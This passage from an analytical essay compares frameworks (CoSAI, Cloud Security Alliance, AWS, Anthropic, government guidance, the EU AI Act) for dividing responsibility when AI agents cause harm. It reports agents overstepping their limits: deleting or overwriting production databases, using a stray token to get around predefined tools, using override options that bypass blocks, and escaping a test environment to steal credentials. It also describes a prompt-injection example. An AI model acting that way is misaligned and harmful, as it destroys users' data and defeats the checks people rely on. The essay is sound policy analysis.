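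The delay also covers only one way of losing data. On 7 May a customer accidentally replaced the volume of a production database. The answer in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) was that a deleted volume had a 48-hour grace period, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped the volume instead. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a later guide, still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that only copies exported elsewhere will survive the deletion of a volume or project. An agent that can wipe a volume, or empty a database with ordinary commands, can therefore cause much the same loss without using volumeDelete.

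Railway's tokens changed least. Other customers responded to sungkhum's post, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, by asking for more narrowly scoped keys. But according to Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, an account token can still perform any action its owner can, and a project token is still limited by environment, not by action. Customers did have to replace their old tokens in October 2026, but because of a separate security incident. According to Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, a post for the rival database company Prisma, Railway disclosed that an intruder might have read passwords and keys that customers stored with it, and cancelled the API and project tokens created before the incident. That removed any forgotten tokens like the one PocketOS's agent had found, but customers can create new ones with the same powers.

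### Railway's claim about predefined tools

Railway's connection for agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach outside tools. The agent chooses from tools that Railway has defined instead of writing its own API requests. Abdelwahab also describes short-lived tokens and a consent page where the customer picks which projects the agent can reach. Because the tools are predefined, Abdelwahab concludes, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

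The conclusion does not follow, and the PocketOS case is a counterexample. A list of tools limits what an agent can do through the MCP connection, but an agent that can also run commands on a developer's machine can bypass the list. PocketOS's agent did this when it found a token and wrote its own request. An agent with the MCP connection could do the same wherever a customer has left an account token in a file.

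A predefined tool can also be destructive. An early, experimental version of the connection deliberately left out destructive actions, but Railway has since added tools that delete a database's backups, overwrite its current state with an older one and reset its password. A version that runs on the customer's own machine has a tool for removing volumes. Another tool passes a request in ordinary language to Railway's own agent, so what an outside agent can do depends partly on how Railway's agent interprets the request.

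Railway relies largely on agent developers to add a confirmation step for its most dangerous tools. It marks these tools as destructive and says that "clients that respect these hints will prompt for confirmation", where a client is software like Cursor. The user sees no prompt if the client ignores the marking or the customer has told it to approve everything. The version on the customer's machine shows a preview and then requires the caller to send "confirm: true", but an agent can send that without asking anyone.

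The limits that Abdelwahab describes are also not the default. An agent now connects by reusing the developer's existing Railway login, unless the developer chooses OAuth, which has a consent page. Railway advises customers to keep the connection to "non-critical environments where possible", which suggests that agents can still make mistakes when using it. The connection is nonetheless an improvement for customers who choose OAuth and limit it to a test project, because the token they approve does not reach production.

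An incident with Railway's own agent in July 2026 suggests another limit. A customer reports asking the agent to install a program alongside a live application (denseflux, 2026, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*). The agent created a new database for the program but then gave the program the address of the production database, which the program overwrote. Railway had said that its agent submits all destructive operations for review. Setting a database address does not look destructive, so a check based on the type of command could easily miss it.

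Railway, which had built the agent and ran the database, refused to restore the data, so the customer bore the whole loss. Railway's automated support treats anything the agent does on a customer's behalf as a "user-initiated" action, for which Railway offers no recovery. The automated support also told the customer to turn on backups, then said they were not available on the customer's cheaper plan.

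### A similar deletion on Supabase

The same kind of loss occurred in July 2026 at Supabase, another database host, with a newer model. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production environment for the test one and destroyed the database. The developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions, and backups saved only part of the data.

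PocketOS had similar problems: an agent that confused two environments, permissions far wider than the task required, and inadequate backups. The newer model evidently did not remove the risk, although one case cannot show whether such mistakes have become rarer, since the many tasks that agents finish without trouble are not reported. Railway's repair did not help this developer either, because a safeguard in one company's API protects only that company's customers, whichever agent they use.

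## Published frameworks for dividing duties over AI agents

After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the founder blamed the host and the agent's developer, the host pointed to the token, and many programmers blamed PocketOS. Several published frameworks try to settle such disputes in advance by dividing duties among the parties. They come from cloud companies, industry bodies and governments, and most date from between November 2025 and June 2026. They cover the model provider, the agent developer and the deploying organisation in some detail, but assign almost no duties to the service the agent calls.

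### Microsoft's three layers

By September 2024, Microsoft had published a version of its cloud shared responsibility model for AI. This version divides an AI product into three layers. The AI platform runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The AI application connects the model to users, data and other software. AI usage covers how people work with the product, including who has access and what training they receive.

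As in the cloud model, the customer's share depends on the type of service. A company that uses a finished product such as Copilot leaves the first two layers largely to Microsoft. If it builds its own application on Azure's AI services, it has to secure that application, and if it runs its own model on rented machines, it has to secure the model too. In every case, according to Microsoft, the customer manages how its people use the service and secures its own data. Microsoft advises newcomers to start with finished products because they leave the customer the least to secure.

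However, the model has only two parties. Microsoft's *AI security best practices* refers to a companion model for agents, which also divides duties between the customer and Microsoft. If a Microsoft agent deletes the shop's files at Amazon, that division gives Amazon no duties. Microsoft does expect the application's safety system to inspect exchanges with plugins and data connectors, but that check happens on the agent's side of the connection.

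Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for managing agents. As SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, interprets Microsoft's position, Microsoft provides tools for monitoring, policy and audit, while the customer configures them, decides what agents may do and "owns the outcomes". SoftwareOne considers this division reasonable but not settled. Under this interpretation, the shop could buy every tool Microsoft offers and still bear the whole loss.

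### Five layers and eight roles

The most detailed attempt to extend the cloud model to several suppliers is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved on 26 May. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry project, and CoSAI (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors. Its framework has five layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party |
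|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Company rules, legal compliance, staff training | Deploying organisation |
| AI information | The data an AI system can reach and keep | Deploying organisation and model provider |
| AI application | The product, its tools and its safety checks | Application developer and agentic provider |
| AI platform | Computing power and the service that runs the model | Platform provider and model provider |
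| AI model provider | Training data, model safety and documentation | Model provider |

CoSAI also defines eight roles: model providers, companies that serve models, AI platform providers, agentic platform providers, application developers, data providers, users, and the people who govern AI within an organisation. It splits the agent developer's work between two of them. An agentic platform provider supplies the software that lets a model plan and use tools, and an application developer turns that software into a product, though one company can do both.

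CoSAI then varies the division across four operating models: a finished application, a managed platform for models, a managed platform for agents, and rented infrastructure. For example, the instructions that tell a model how to call its tools are the responsibility of the application developer in a finished application, the agentic provider on a managed platform, and the customer on rented infrastructure.

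CoSAI's summary of the operating models is less clear than these examples. It marks the provider's side as "provider-managed" in every cell, even where the customer's side is marked "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer. Readers have to turn to the appendix to learn that on rented infrastructure the provider manages the machines and the customer manages nearly everything else.

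### From a prompt injection to a deletion

CoSAI demonstrates the framework with a prompt injection, an attack in which someone feeds a model text containing instructions that its operator never intended it to follow. The attack gets past the safeguards of a customer-service chatbot, which then reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability among four parties:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses.
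- The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer is accountable for the safeguards, input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot could use, and having a plan for incidents.

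Dividing responsibility for an incident is better than arguing over a single culprit, because each party has something different to fix. The developer can tighten the access controls while the model provider works to make the model more resistant to attacks, and neither has to accept blame for the whole incident first.

The example is an easy one, though, because the four parties between them control everything that failed. Now suppose that the shop buys a finished agent, which finds an old token and uses it to delete the order database at an outside host, much as happened to PocketOS. Applying CoSAI's assignments gives the following result:

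| What went wrong | Who is accountable under CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|
| The model chose a destructive command that nobody had requested | Model provider, for the model's safety |
| The agent could run the command without approval | Application developer, for the product's safety checks |
| The agent could reach a token it did not need | The shop, for access management; the application developer, for secure connections to other services |
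| The host offered no token that excluded deletion | No role |
| The host destroyed the data at once | No role |

None of the eight roles fits the host. The closest is the AI platform provider, but CoSAI defines it as a company that supplies infrastructure and services for hosting, training or running AI models, and this host only stores a database. Even if the host counted as a data provider, which supplies data for training or for a model to work on, when the agent read a record, that role's duties cover the quality, origin, privacy and classification of data, not its deletion. CoSAI does ask platform providers for secure gateways and limits on how often an agent can call an API, but such a limit would not prevent a loss caused by a single call.

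The ordinary cloud models already cover the host as a cloud service, as CoSAI could point out, but they leave tokens and backups to the customer and don't settle whether a delete command should be reversible. A company that adopted both kinds of framework would still have no one assigned to the last two rows of the table, where PocketOS's host later made its most useful repair.

CoSAI also requires that people be able to intervene while an autonomous agent is working. In its example, an incident commander halts the agent within ten seconds of a safety violation. PocketOS's founder said the deletion took nine seconds, so a halt at the ten-second limit would have come too late. Human intervention can stop an agent partway through many harmful steps, but a single irreversible command has to be checked before it runs.

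### One accountable party, or two

CoSAI's central principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. Its treatment of autonomy departs from this. Borrowing from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5 and moves accountability for their behaviour as they become more independent:

- At L0 and L1, the system only gives information or takes single steps that a person initiates, as in code completion. The user or the deploying organisation is accountable.
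- At L2, the agent acts after a person approves its plan, and at L3 it acts within set limits while a person monitors it. Accountability shifts to the application developer, who must build the approval process or enforce the limits.
- At L4, a person handles only exceptions, and at L5 a person reviews the work afterwards. The application developer and the agentic provider share accountability.

At L4 and L5, the deploying organisation is still accountable for defining the agent's operating limits and for the rules on when people step in.

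On a plain reading, the shared accountability at L4 and L5 contradicts the principle. One could try to resolve this by dividing "behaviour" into smaller components, so that the agentic provider answers for the permission system and the application developer for configuring it. This works when one of those components fails, but agents also cause harm through a series of steps that are each permitted. If an agent is allowed to archive old orders and to empty the archive, and it does both in one night, the permission system and its configuration may each have worked as intended. Each supplier could then blame the other, which is the situation CoSAI set out to end. This would arise mostly with the agents that people supervise least.

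CoSAI's table of evidence has a milder form of the problem because it lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. That can be consistent with the principle, since a layer contains several components, but a customer with a complaint about "the application layer" would still have to work out which company to contact.

The levels also depend on settings that customers can change. Suppose the shop's agent is L2 because it asks for approval before it acts, but the owner tires of the prompts and turns them off. If the agent then ran overnight with nobody watching, it would be closer to L4. CoSAI would now hold two suppliers accountable for the agent's behaviour, although the shop made it riskier. The shop would still be accountable for the limits it had set, but a developer has good reason to resist a rule that lets a customer increase the developer's accountability by turning off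 approval prompts.

CoSAI asks deploying organisations to classify their agents and, from L3 upwards, to review the classification every quarter. Suppliers don't have to agree with the result, so for L5 CoSAI recommends contract clauses on who is accountable for the agent's decisions. The framework leaves penalties and liability to contracts and the law, much as the cloud models do. A small shop that accepts standard terms therefore can't use it to make a supplier pay.

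### The Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance first divided 247 control objectives, or security goals, among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, application provider, customer, and a provider that coordinates models and other services. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, published on 22 June 2026, maps those assignments onto a ten-layer design for agents and adds an "Agent Owner", who has ultimate accountability for everything the agent does. The owner can pay others to run the agent or check its work, but can't delegate this accountability. The model also traces accountability when an agent hands part of a task to another agent.

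The owner would usually be the deploying organisation, so the shop would answer for the deleted orders whichever supplier had failed.

The main argument for an owner is that people harmed by an agent need someone to turn to. A customer whose order has gone missing knows the shop but has probably never heard of the agent's developer. CoSAI cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to pay $812.02. The passenger could not reasonably have been expected to find out whether the model, the instructions or the airline's web page was at fault.

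As the owner, the shop will also be more careful about which agent to buy and what access to give it if it can't pass the consequences to someone else. There is less to dispute when there are no gaps between roles.

However, the owner may be unable to prevent the loss, which was also Chuvakin's objection to the cloud model. The shop is also unlikely to recover much from its suppliers if their contracts cap liability at a year's fees, as AWS's does. The developer then loses little by selling an agent with poor safeguards.

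CoSAI's division handles repairs better because it assigns each one to a company that can make it. It also gives customers specific things to request before they buy, since CoSAI's minimum requirements for an agentic provider include documents describing the agent's behaviour and override mechanism, and an outside audit of the provider's security. But the division works only if the parties accept their assignments, and it has the gaps described above.

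The two approaches are compatible. The shop could answer to its customers for the whole loss while the developer still had a duty to fix the approval step. Non-delegable accountability becomes harmful when a supplier treats it as a reason to do nothing. Railway came close to this when it refused to restore the database that a customer had lost through Railway's own agent.

### AWS's scopes

AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by the time CoSAI released its framework. AWS's main contribution is *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on 21 November 2025, which helps an organisation decide what safeguards an agent needs. AWS distinguishes agency, meaning what an agent is permitted to do, from autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person. An agent that is permitted to change every database but must ask a person before each change has high agency and low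 autonomy.

AWS combines the two into four scopes and illustrates them with an agent that schedules meetings. In Scope 1, the agent finds free times and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2, the agent books the meeting after a person approves, and in Scope 3 it books without asking. In Scope 4, the agent reads in a summary of an earlier meeting that people want another one and arranges it unprompted. For each scope, AWS lists controls in six areas, including identity, logging and limits on the agent's actions.

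AWS addresses the whole matrix to the organisation that builds or deploys the agent, rather than dividing it between parties. That organisation has to assess its own scope and supply what is missing. The distinction between agency and autonomy is still useful for dividing duties, because different parties control them. A service that agents call can limit their agency by refusing a command, whichever agent sends it. Autonomy depends on whether the agent developer has built an approval step and whether the deploying organisation has left it on.

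AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, published in 2026, summarizes the company's advice to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. AWS recommends that fixed rules outside the agent determine which tools the agent can use and what it can do with them, because a model cannot reliably enforce limits on itself. AWS also warns against asking people to approve everything, because they begin to approve by reflex and liability shifts to someone "placed in a position to fail". It reserves approval for serious actions, such as changing valuable production data.

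Amazon sells Bedrock AgentCore, which enforces such rules between an agent and its tools. The principle has merit regardless of who sells the product. But a gateway that the customer buys and configures is the customer's safeguard. An agent with a stray token could also bypass it, just as it could bypass Railway's predefined tools.

### Anthropic's four components

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published on 9 April 2026, describes an agent as a model, a harness (the instructions and limits the model works under), tools, and the environment it runs in. Anthropic emphasises that a well-trained model can still do harm through a badly configured harness, a tool with too much power, or an exposed environment.

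Anthropic does not assign the components to parties, but they correspond fairly well to the four parties around a typical agent. The model provider controls the model, the agent developer controls the harness, and the deploying organisation controls most of the environment. The tools include other companies' services, which CoSAI's roles do not cover, but Anthropic's description gives the operators of those services no specific duties.

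Anthropic is most specific about its own work. It trains its Claude models to pause in ambiguous situations, monitors traffic for attacks and pays outsiders to test its defences. In some of its products, users can allow an action, block it or require approval each time. Customers have to decide which tools, data and permissions to give an agent and where to run it. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, which suggests the training has some effect. But this measures only how often Claude asks, and a model could ask about many small matters and still delete a database without asking.

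### Government guidance

The most specific government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

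The agencies divide their advice by stage of work. The advice on design is mainly for developers, that on building and testing for developers and vendors, and that on deployment and daily use for vendors and operators. An operator here is roughly the deploying organisation. The boundaries are loose, since the agencies encourage each group to consult the others' sections.

The agencies are firmer on who decides when an agent needs approval. The system's designers or operators must decide this and may not leave it to the agent. A person must approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, beforehand. The agencies also tell organisations to classify actions by how reversible they are and, until standards mature, to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

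Much of this depends on companies outside the guidance's audience. An operator can give an agent the narrowest token available, but at a host like Railway even that token is too broad. The agencies also want agents and services to prove their identities to each other with cryptographic certificates on every API call, which an operator can't arrange unless the service supports it. An operator could refuse to use services that lack these features. That may be realistic for a large bank, but a small business would often have to move its database to another host.

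An August 2026 case shows the importance of the service an agent calls. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked classes in an Australian gym's system further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The ASD connected the case to its guidance on agents that achieve a goal in ways the user did not intend, which fairly describes the agent's part. But the booking system apparently let one customer's agent change a stranger's place on the list, which it should presumably have refused to let any customer do, with or without an agent.

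Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) earlier, on 22 January 2026, for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. The last part gives users a share of the responsibility and requires the organisation to equip them for it. For example, a bookkeeper cannot reasonably be expected to question an agent's request to "reset the environment" unless someone has explained what the agent can reach.

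### The EU AI Act's value chain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, unlike the other frameworks here. Its two main roles are the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it, and build in automatic logging and adequate protection against errors and attacks. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

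Article 25 deals with the value chain, the series of companies that contribute to a system. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use. This rule is clearer than CoSAI's autonomy levels because it assigns the duties to the company that makes the change.

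The same article comes closest to covering services that an agent calls. A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source tools are mostly exempt. If the shop used an agent to screen applicants and the agent relied on an outside database, the database company might have to sign such an agreement, but the Act would not specifically require the company to make deletions reversible. A coding agent that repairs a test environment, like the PocketOS agent, would probably not be high-risk, so none of these duties would apply.

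Where there is no legal duty, obligations pass along the chain by contract. In *The shared responsibility model for responsible AI*, ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, asks AI platforms to explain a model provider's terms in language their own customers can understand. For instance, if the model provider may train on user data, the platform should tell its customers and offer a way to opt out. Such terms pass from the model provider down to the user, so a database host outside that chain would not normally see them.

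### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Main audience | Who answers for the agent's actions | What it asks of the called service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI model | Microsoft's customers | Depends on the layer and type of service; the customer always has duties over usage | Nothing specific |
| CoSAI | All suppliers and the deploying organisation | Moves from user to developer, then to developer and agentic provider jointly | No role |
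| Cloud Security Alliance | Five supply-chain roles | The Agent Owner, always | No separate role, though it identifies tool use across organisations as a difficulty |
| AWS's matrix | Organisations building or deploying agents | Not divided | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic | Customers, industry and policymakers | Not divided; all parties need defences | Treats tools as a component, without duties for their operators |
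| ASD's ACSC and partner agencies | Developers, vendors and operators | Operators must assign responsibility clearly | Nothing directly, but several measures need its cooperation |
| IMDA, Singapore | Deploying organisations | Humans in the organisation, with a part for end users | Not its audience |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties | A written agreement to help the provider, for high-risk systems |

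The frameworks agree more than their differing terms suggest. Nearly all leave the deploying organisation to decide what an agent may access, and those that discuss oversight recommend that people be able to approve or stop serious actions. They differ mainly on what happens when these measures fail and several companies contributed to the failure.

The frameworks assign no duties to the services that agents call, partly because of who wrote the frameworks and for whom. A company that publishes advice on AI naturally thinks of the businesses that build and use it. A database host may not see itself as part of an AI system, but it becomes part of one when a customer connects an agent, possibly without the host's knowledge.

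### Evidence on incidents

None of the frameworks comes with evidence that it has reduced incidents, and no independent study appears to have tested one. CoSAI lists benefits such as an end to finger-pointing and faster responses from vendors, but gives no figures. The frameworks are also new. The final phase of CoSAI's adoption plan lasts 12 months, so a company that began on the day of publication could not have finished by December 2026.

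Some of CoSAI's measures of success would not show a reduction anyway. In the first week, a company succeeds if it has mapped all its AI systems to the five layers and sorted all its vendors by role. The shop could do both while its agent held a token that could delete everything. CoSAI's later requirements are more informative. Companies with L2 or L3 agents should test every quarter whether a person can override the agents, and those with L4 or L5 agents should test the shutdown switch at least monthly. A failed test would reveal a weakness before an incident did.

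Publishing a framework may not change behaviour, even at the company that publishes it. AWS's matrix recommends tighter controls as agents gain agency and autonomy. Less than a month after it appeared, AWS had the Kiro outage, which Amazon blamed on overly broad permissions. Nobody has reported whether the engineers involved used the matrix, so the outage isn't evidence that the matrix fails when people follow it.

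A proper test would have to count the commands agents run as well as the incidents they cause. Suppose companies that adopt a framework report four destructive incidents in a year and other companies report eight. If the adopters' agents ran one million commands and the others' agents ran four million, the adopters had twice as many incidents per command. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies careful enough to adopt a framework may also notice and report more of their incidents.

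Testing agents before deployment avoids some of these problems but has its own. Anthropic notes that there is no rigorous standard for comparing how well agents resist prompt injection or admit uncertainty, and that companies use their own methods without independent verification. The joint guidance adds that test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

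A large company could learn more by testing a single duty. It could require a person's approval for deletions in half its teams, chosen at random, and compare how many deletions staff later had to reverse in each half. The result would apply only to that safeguard and company, but it would be the first direct measurement of whether assigning the duty made a difference.

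## Where agent developers resemble cloud customers and where they do not

The cloud precedent is useful for agents only to the extent that agent developers resemble cloud customers. Both depend on a powerful service that another company designed, and both can cause serious harm by giving a program more access than it needs. But a cloud customer usually bears much of the loss from this mistake itself, while the loss from an agent developer's mistake falls mainly on the organisation that deployed the agent.

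### Likenesses

Many people who connect agents to services are not specialists, just as many cloud customers lack the skills to handle their share of security. Abdelwahab reports that a lot of Railway's users now arrive through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than the platform's designers had expected.

Professional developers also struggle to secure their agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM researchers' attempts to break into two proprietary agent products in 2025. Both times, the researchers ran their own code on the systems that hosted the agents. One product team had assumed that a user who asked the agent to review a problem was consenting to anything it then did. The other product had few restrictions because its designers expected users to add safeguards before deploying their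 agents. Each team had left a duty to its users without checking that they could perform it.

Agent settings can be as confusing as the old permissions on storage buckets. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. Its rules apply at several levels, such as the whole system, one session or one tool. It is hard to work out which rule overrides which, so a user can write a rule that does not do what they intended.

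Tokens and roles often grant more permissions than the task needs. Capital One's firewall could read credit card applications, and PocketOS's token for changing web domains could delete a database. The extra permissions did no harm until something else went wrong, so nobody had a pressing reason to remove them.

A service can also protect all its callers with one default. AWS's block on public buckets applies whether a person, a script or an agent tries to make files public, and Railway's delay also covers deletions by future agents. As with AWS's changes to its defaults, any new restriction may break customers' existing scripts.

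### Differences

ASD's ACSC warns that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, because of randomness in the model and differences in the context or environment. A misconfigured storage bucket stays misconfigured, so a cloud customer can find it with a scan before an attacker does, but an agent developer cannot scan for a bad command that the agent has not yet issued.

Watching an agent before making a change is less reassuring for the same reason. AWS's customers could watch a machine before enforcing IMDSv2 and rely on what they saw, because ordinary software does much the same thing every day. An agent that makes a disastrous choice in one run out of 1,000 will get through 100 test runs without making one about 90% of the time. Contracts have a related problem. According to *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement*, by the law firm Bristows, a warranty that software will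 perform to its specification is harder to apply when the same input can produce different outputs, so the parties may do better to define which actions are in scope.

This difference strengthens the case for limits outside the agent, because a service that blocks a command will block it on every run, regardless of what led the agent to send it.

An AI agent also usually involves more companies than a cloud service does. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) lists a cloud operator, a model provider, an agent provider and several tool providers behind a single user's agent. When there are only two parties, any duty the provider disclaims falls to the customer, who can learn this from the provider's shared responsibility model. With five or six, each can disclaim a duty because it believes another has it. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* observes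 that after a failure everyone has a reasonable-sounding explanation of why it is someone else's problem. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece in Security Boulevard, says that when its author's security company reported flaws in several AI tools, almost all the vendors replied that the flaws were not their problem.

An agent developer may have no contract with the services its agent calls. AWS could email customers whose buckets were public, and Snowflake could set its customers a deadline to adopt MFA. A database host can contact a shop that has an account with it, but it may not know which company built the shop's agent, and it has no agreement that lets it demand changes from that company.

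The most detailed discussion of this gap is IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from a working group of lawyers, academics and companies in Singapore. In its hypothetical case, a user asks her agent to book a class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the company that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the company's servers and exposes other people's files. The working group treated the storage company as a third party with little control over the agent. It left open whether such a company should have to guard against agents specifically, and suggested that the answer might depend on whether the company knew of or wanted their use.

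Finally, much of the cloud evidence concerns disclosure. In the cases of the public buckets, Capital One, Snowflake and the stolen Microsoft key, outsiders read or copied data, which nobody can undo. Agents can also delete data, make payments and send emails. Deletion is the easiest to reverse, if the service uses soft delete. A payment may be recoverable if the recipient or a bank cooperates. A sent email, like a disclosure, cannot be undone, so the service has to block it or hold it for a few minutes before sending. Evidence that a default kept buckets private therefore supports an undo period only indirectly, and the UniSuper and PocketOS cases support it better.

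### The case for safeguards in the called service

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), Will Madden of Prisma, which makes database software, argues that the tools are at fault when agents delete databases. He says database tools have long been designed on the assumption that users know what they are doing, and agents make the same mistakes as people, only faster. Older versions of Prisma's own software suggested wiping the whole database to resolve certain errors, and both people and agents followed the suggestion.

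Madden's best argument is that warnings don't work on agents. When a tool blocks a risky command, the error message often includes the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it. In one case Madden cites, an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables. Prisma first made its software block the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consented, then removed the reset command from version 8. Prisma has a commercial interest in this argument, but Crane, a Railway customer who had lost data, made much the same case against Railway.

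Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. So the argument applies more strongly to the database host than to Prisma, because the host receives the command no matter which tool the agent uses.

The best reply is that the provider can't tell from a command what the customer wants. Deleting 2,000 records may be a disaster or the entire purpose of the job, so blocking every mistaken deletion would also block many correct ones. This is a good objection to refusing commands but a weak one to delaying their effect, because the provider can keep deleted data for a month without knowing whether the deletion was a mistake.

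### The case for safeguards on the agent side

The agent side consists of the companies that supply the agent and the organisation that deploys it. They know the task, and they chose to let a program carry it out. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) uses Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions, to argue that whoever receives something and is free to reject it is responsible for accepting it. For example, if the model only recommends a deletion, the agent's software could decline to act on it, so the responsibility passes to the agent and ultimately to its owner.

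The principle favours the agent side less clearly than this suggests, because the service also receives a request it could refuse. Burgess accepts that tools are responsible for the access they allow, though he adds that users typically agree to terms that make them use a tool at their own risk. In the PocketOS case, the agent was responsible for sending the delete command, and Railway for accepting it.

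Eykholt and colleagues argue that developers often rely on vague prompts for security or leave it to users who can't assess the risks, and that telling developers to be more careful won't help much. They want researchers to supply "plug-and-play" protections, such as a ready-made sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) that a developer can add with a simple API call. This would be similar to Google's shared fate, but for agent developers. Railway's delay protects only Railway's customers, while a sandbox covers every service the agent calls, including those that offer no way to undo an action.

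However, if an agent's job includes deleting records, the sandbox has to let its delete commands through. The sandbox can keep the agent away from a stray token in another folder, which would have saved PocketOS, but it can't check whether the agent has chosen the right records. Developers would also have to adopt the sandbox. Most AWS customers left IMDSv2 unenforced for years, although it was free and well documented, so a protection that developers have to add may mainly reach those who were already careful.

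Agent suppliers and their customers also have conflicting interests. The law firm Clifford Chance argues that the supplier "to a large degree, controls whether the AI agent behaves" while the customer bears the consequences. Its *Agentic AI* (2026) finds that technology contracts commonly exclude liability for lost data, which would include a database deleted by an agent, and cap other liability at the fees paid. The contracts may also give the customer no right to see the agent's logs or to override it. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, warns that model providers often disclaim liability for the accuracy of outputs, and that agent suppliers may pass these limits on to their customers. A developer that bears little of the loss has less reason to build a good approval step.

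Suppliers can answer that the customer sets the agent's permissions, as Clifford Chance acknowledges. The supplier of a cheap general-purpose agent doesn't know whether a customer will use it on a mailing list or on medical records, so if it covered all losses, it would have to charge everyone for the worst case. Some members of the IMDA working group also worried that users would be less careful if liability shifted away from them. These are reasonable arguments for limiting what a supplier pays, but the supplier should still build safeguards, because it can make its agent stop before a mass deletion without knowing what the records are worth.

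### The case for following each decision

The research firm theCUBE Research rejects the search for one responsible side. theCUBE Research's *Beyond Shared Responsibility* argues that the cloud model mapped duties onto layers of technology, whereas duties over agents should follow a decision through five stages:

- Intent: who defined the result that the business wanted?
- Authority: who gave the agent its permissions, and to which data and tools?
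- Action: what did the agent do, and which controls applied at that moment?
- Consequence: what changed for the business and for other people?
- Recovery: who reverses the wrong changes, and who decides that it is safe to resume?

The vendor would be responsible for safe defaults, clear controls, reliable records and a way to recover its product. The customer would be responsible for the intended result, the authority it delegates and the decision to resume business. They would share duties such as preserving evidence and agreeing on when an action needs approval. The aim is to name an owner for every step and handover before the agent starts work.

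Dividing responsibility by decision works best for actions that are permitted but wrong. theCUBE Research gives the example of an agent with proper access to customer records and email that sends the records to the wrong person. Every permission is valid, so a division by technical layer reveals no failure, while a division by decision raises the question of who defined the acceptable recipients. It also accounts for recovery. If an agent has changed a customer's record, approved a payment and sent a message, restoring the database won't show which of those actions should stand.

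The main objection to agreeing on an owner for each duty is the amount of work. A bank can agree on handovers with its suppliers, but a small shop accepts standard terms and could not negotiate anything like the Cloud Security Alliance's full list of control objectives. Its agent's developer and its database host may never have dealt with each other. The approach also provides no fallback if nobody names an owner, whereas a default would still apply.

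The stages can also be hard to apply. theCUBE Research describes an incident in which agents trying to pass a test broke out of their environment and stole credentials. It first distinguishes this incident from cases where an agent's actions were fully authorised, but later uses it as an example of an authorised, inappropriate action. If analysts can't classify a well-documented incident consistently, companies in a dispute are unlikely to agree on how to classify one.

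### Clearing out old customer records

IMDA's working group suggests allocating responsibility by each party's control, access to information and closeness to the user. A simpler version is to ask, for each safeguard, who knows what it should be and who can enforce it.

Suppose the online shop keeps 10,000 customer records with a hosted database service. The owner tells an agent to clear out old records, meaning those of the 2,000 customers who have ordered nothing for three years. The agent takes "old" to mean any account opened more than three years ago. That covers 5,000 records, including those of 3,000 customers who still place orders. No attacker is involved, and the agent can't do the job without permission to delete records.

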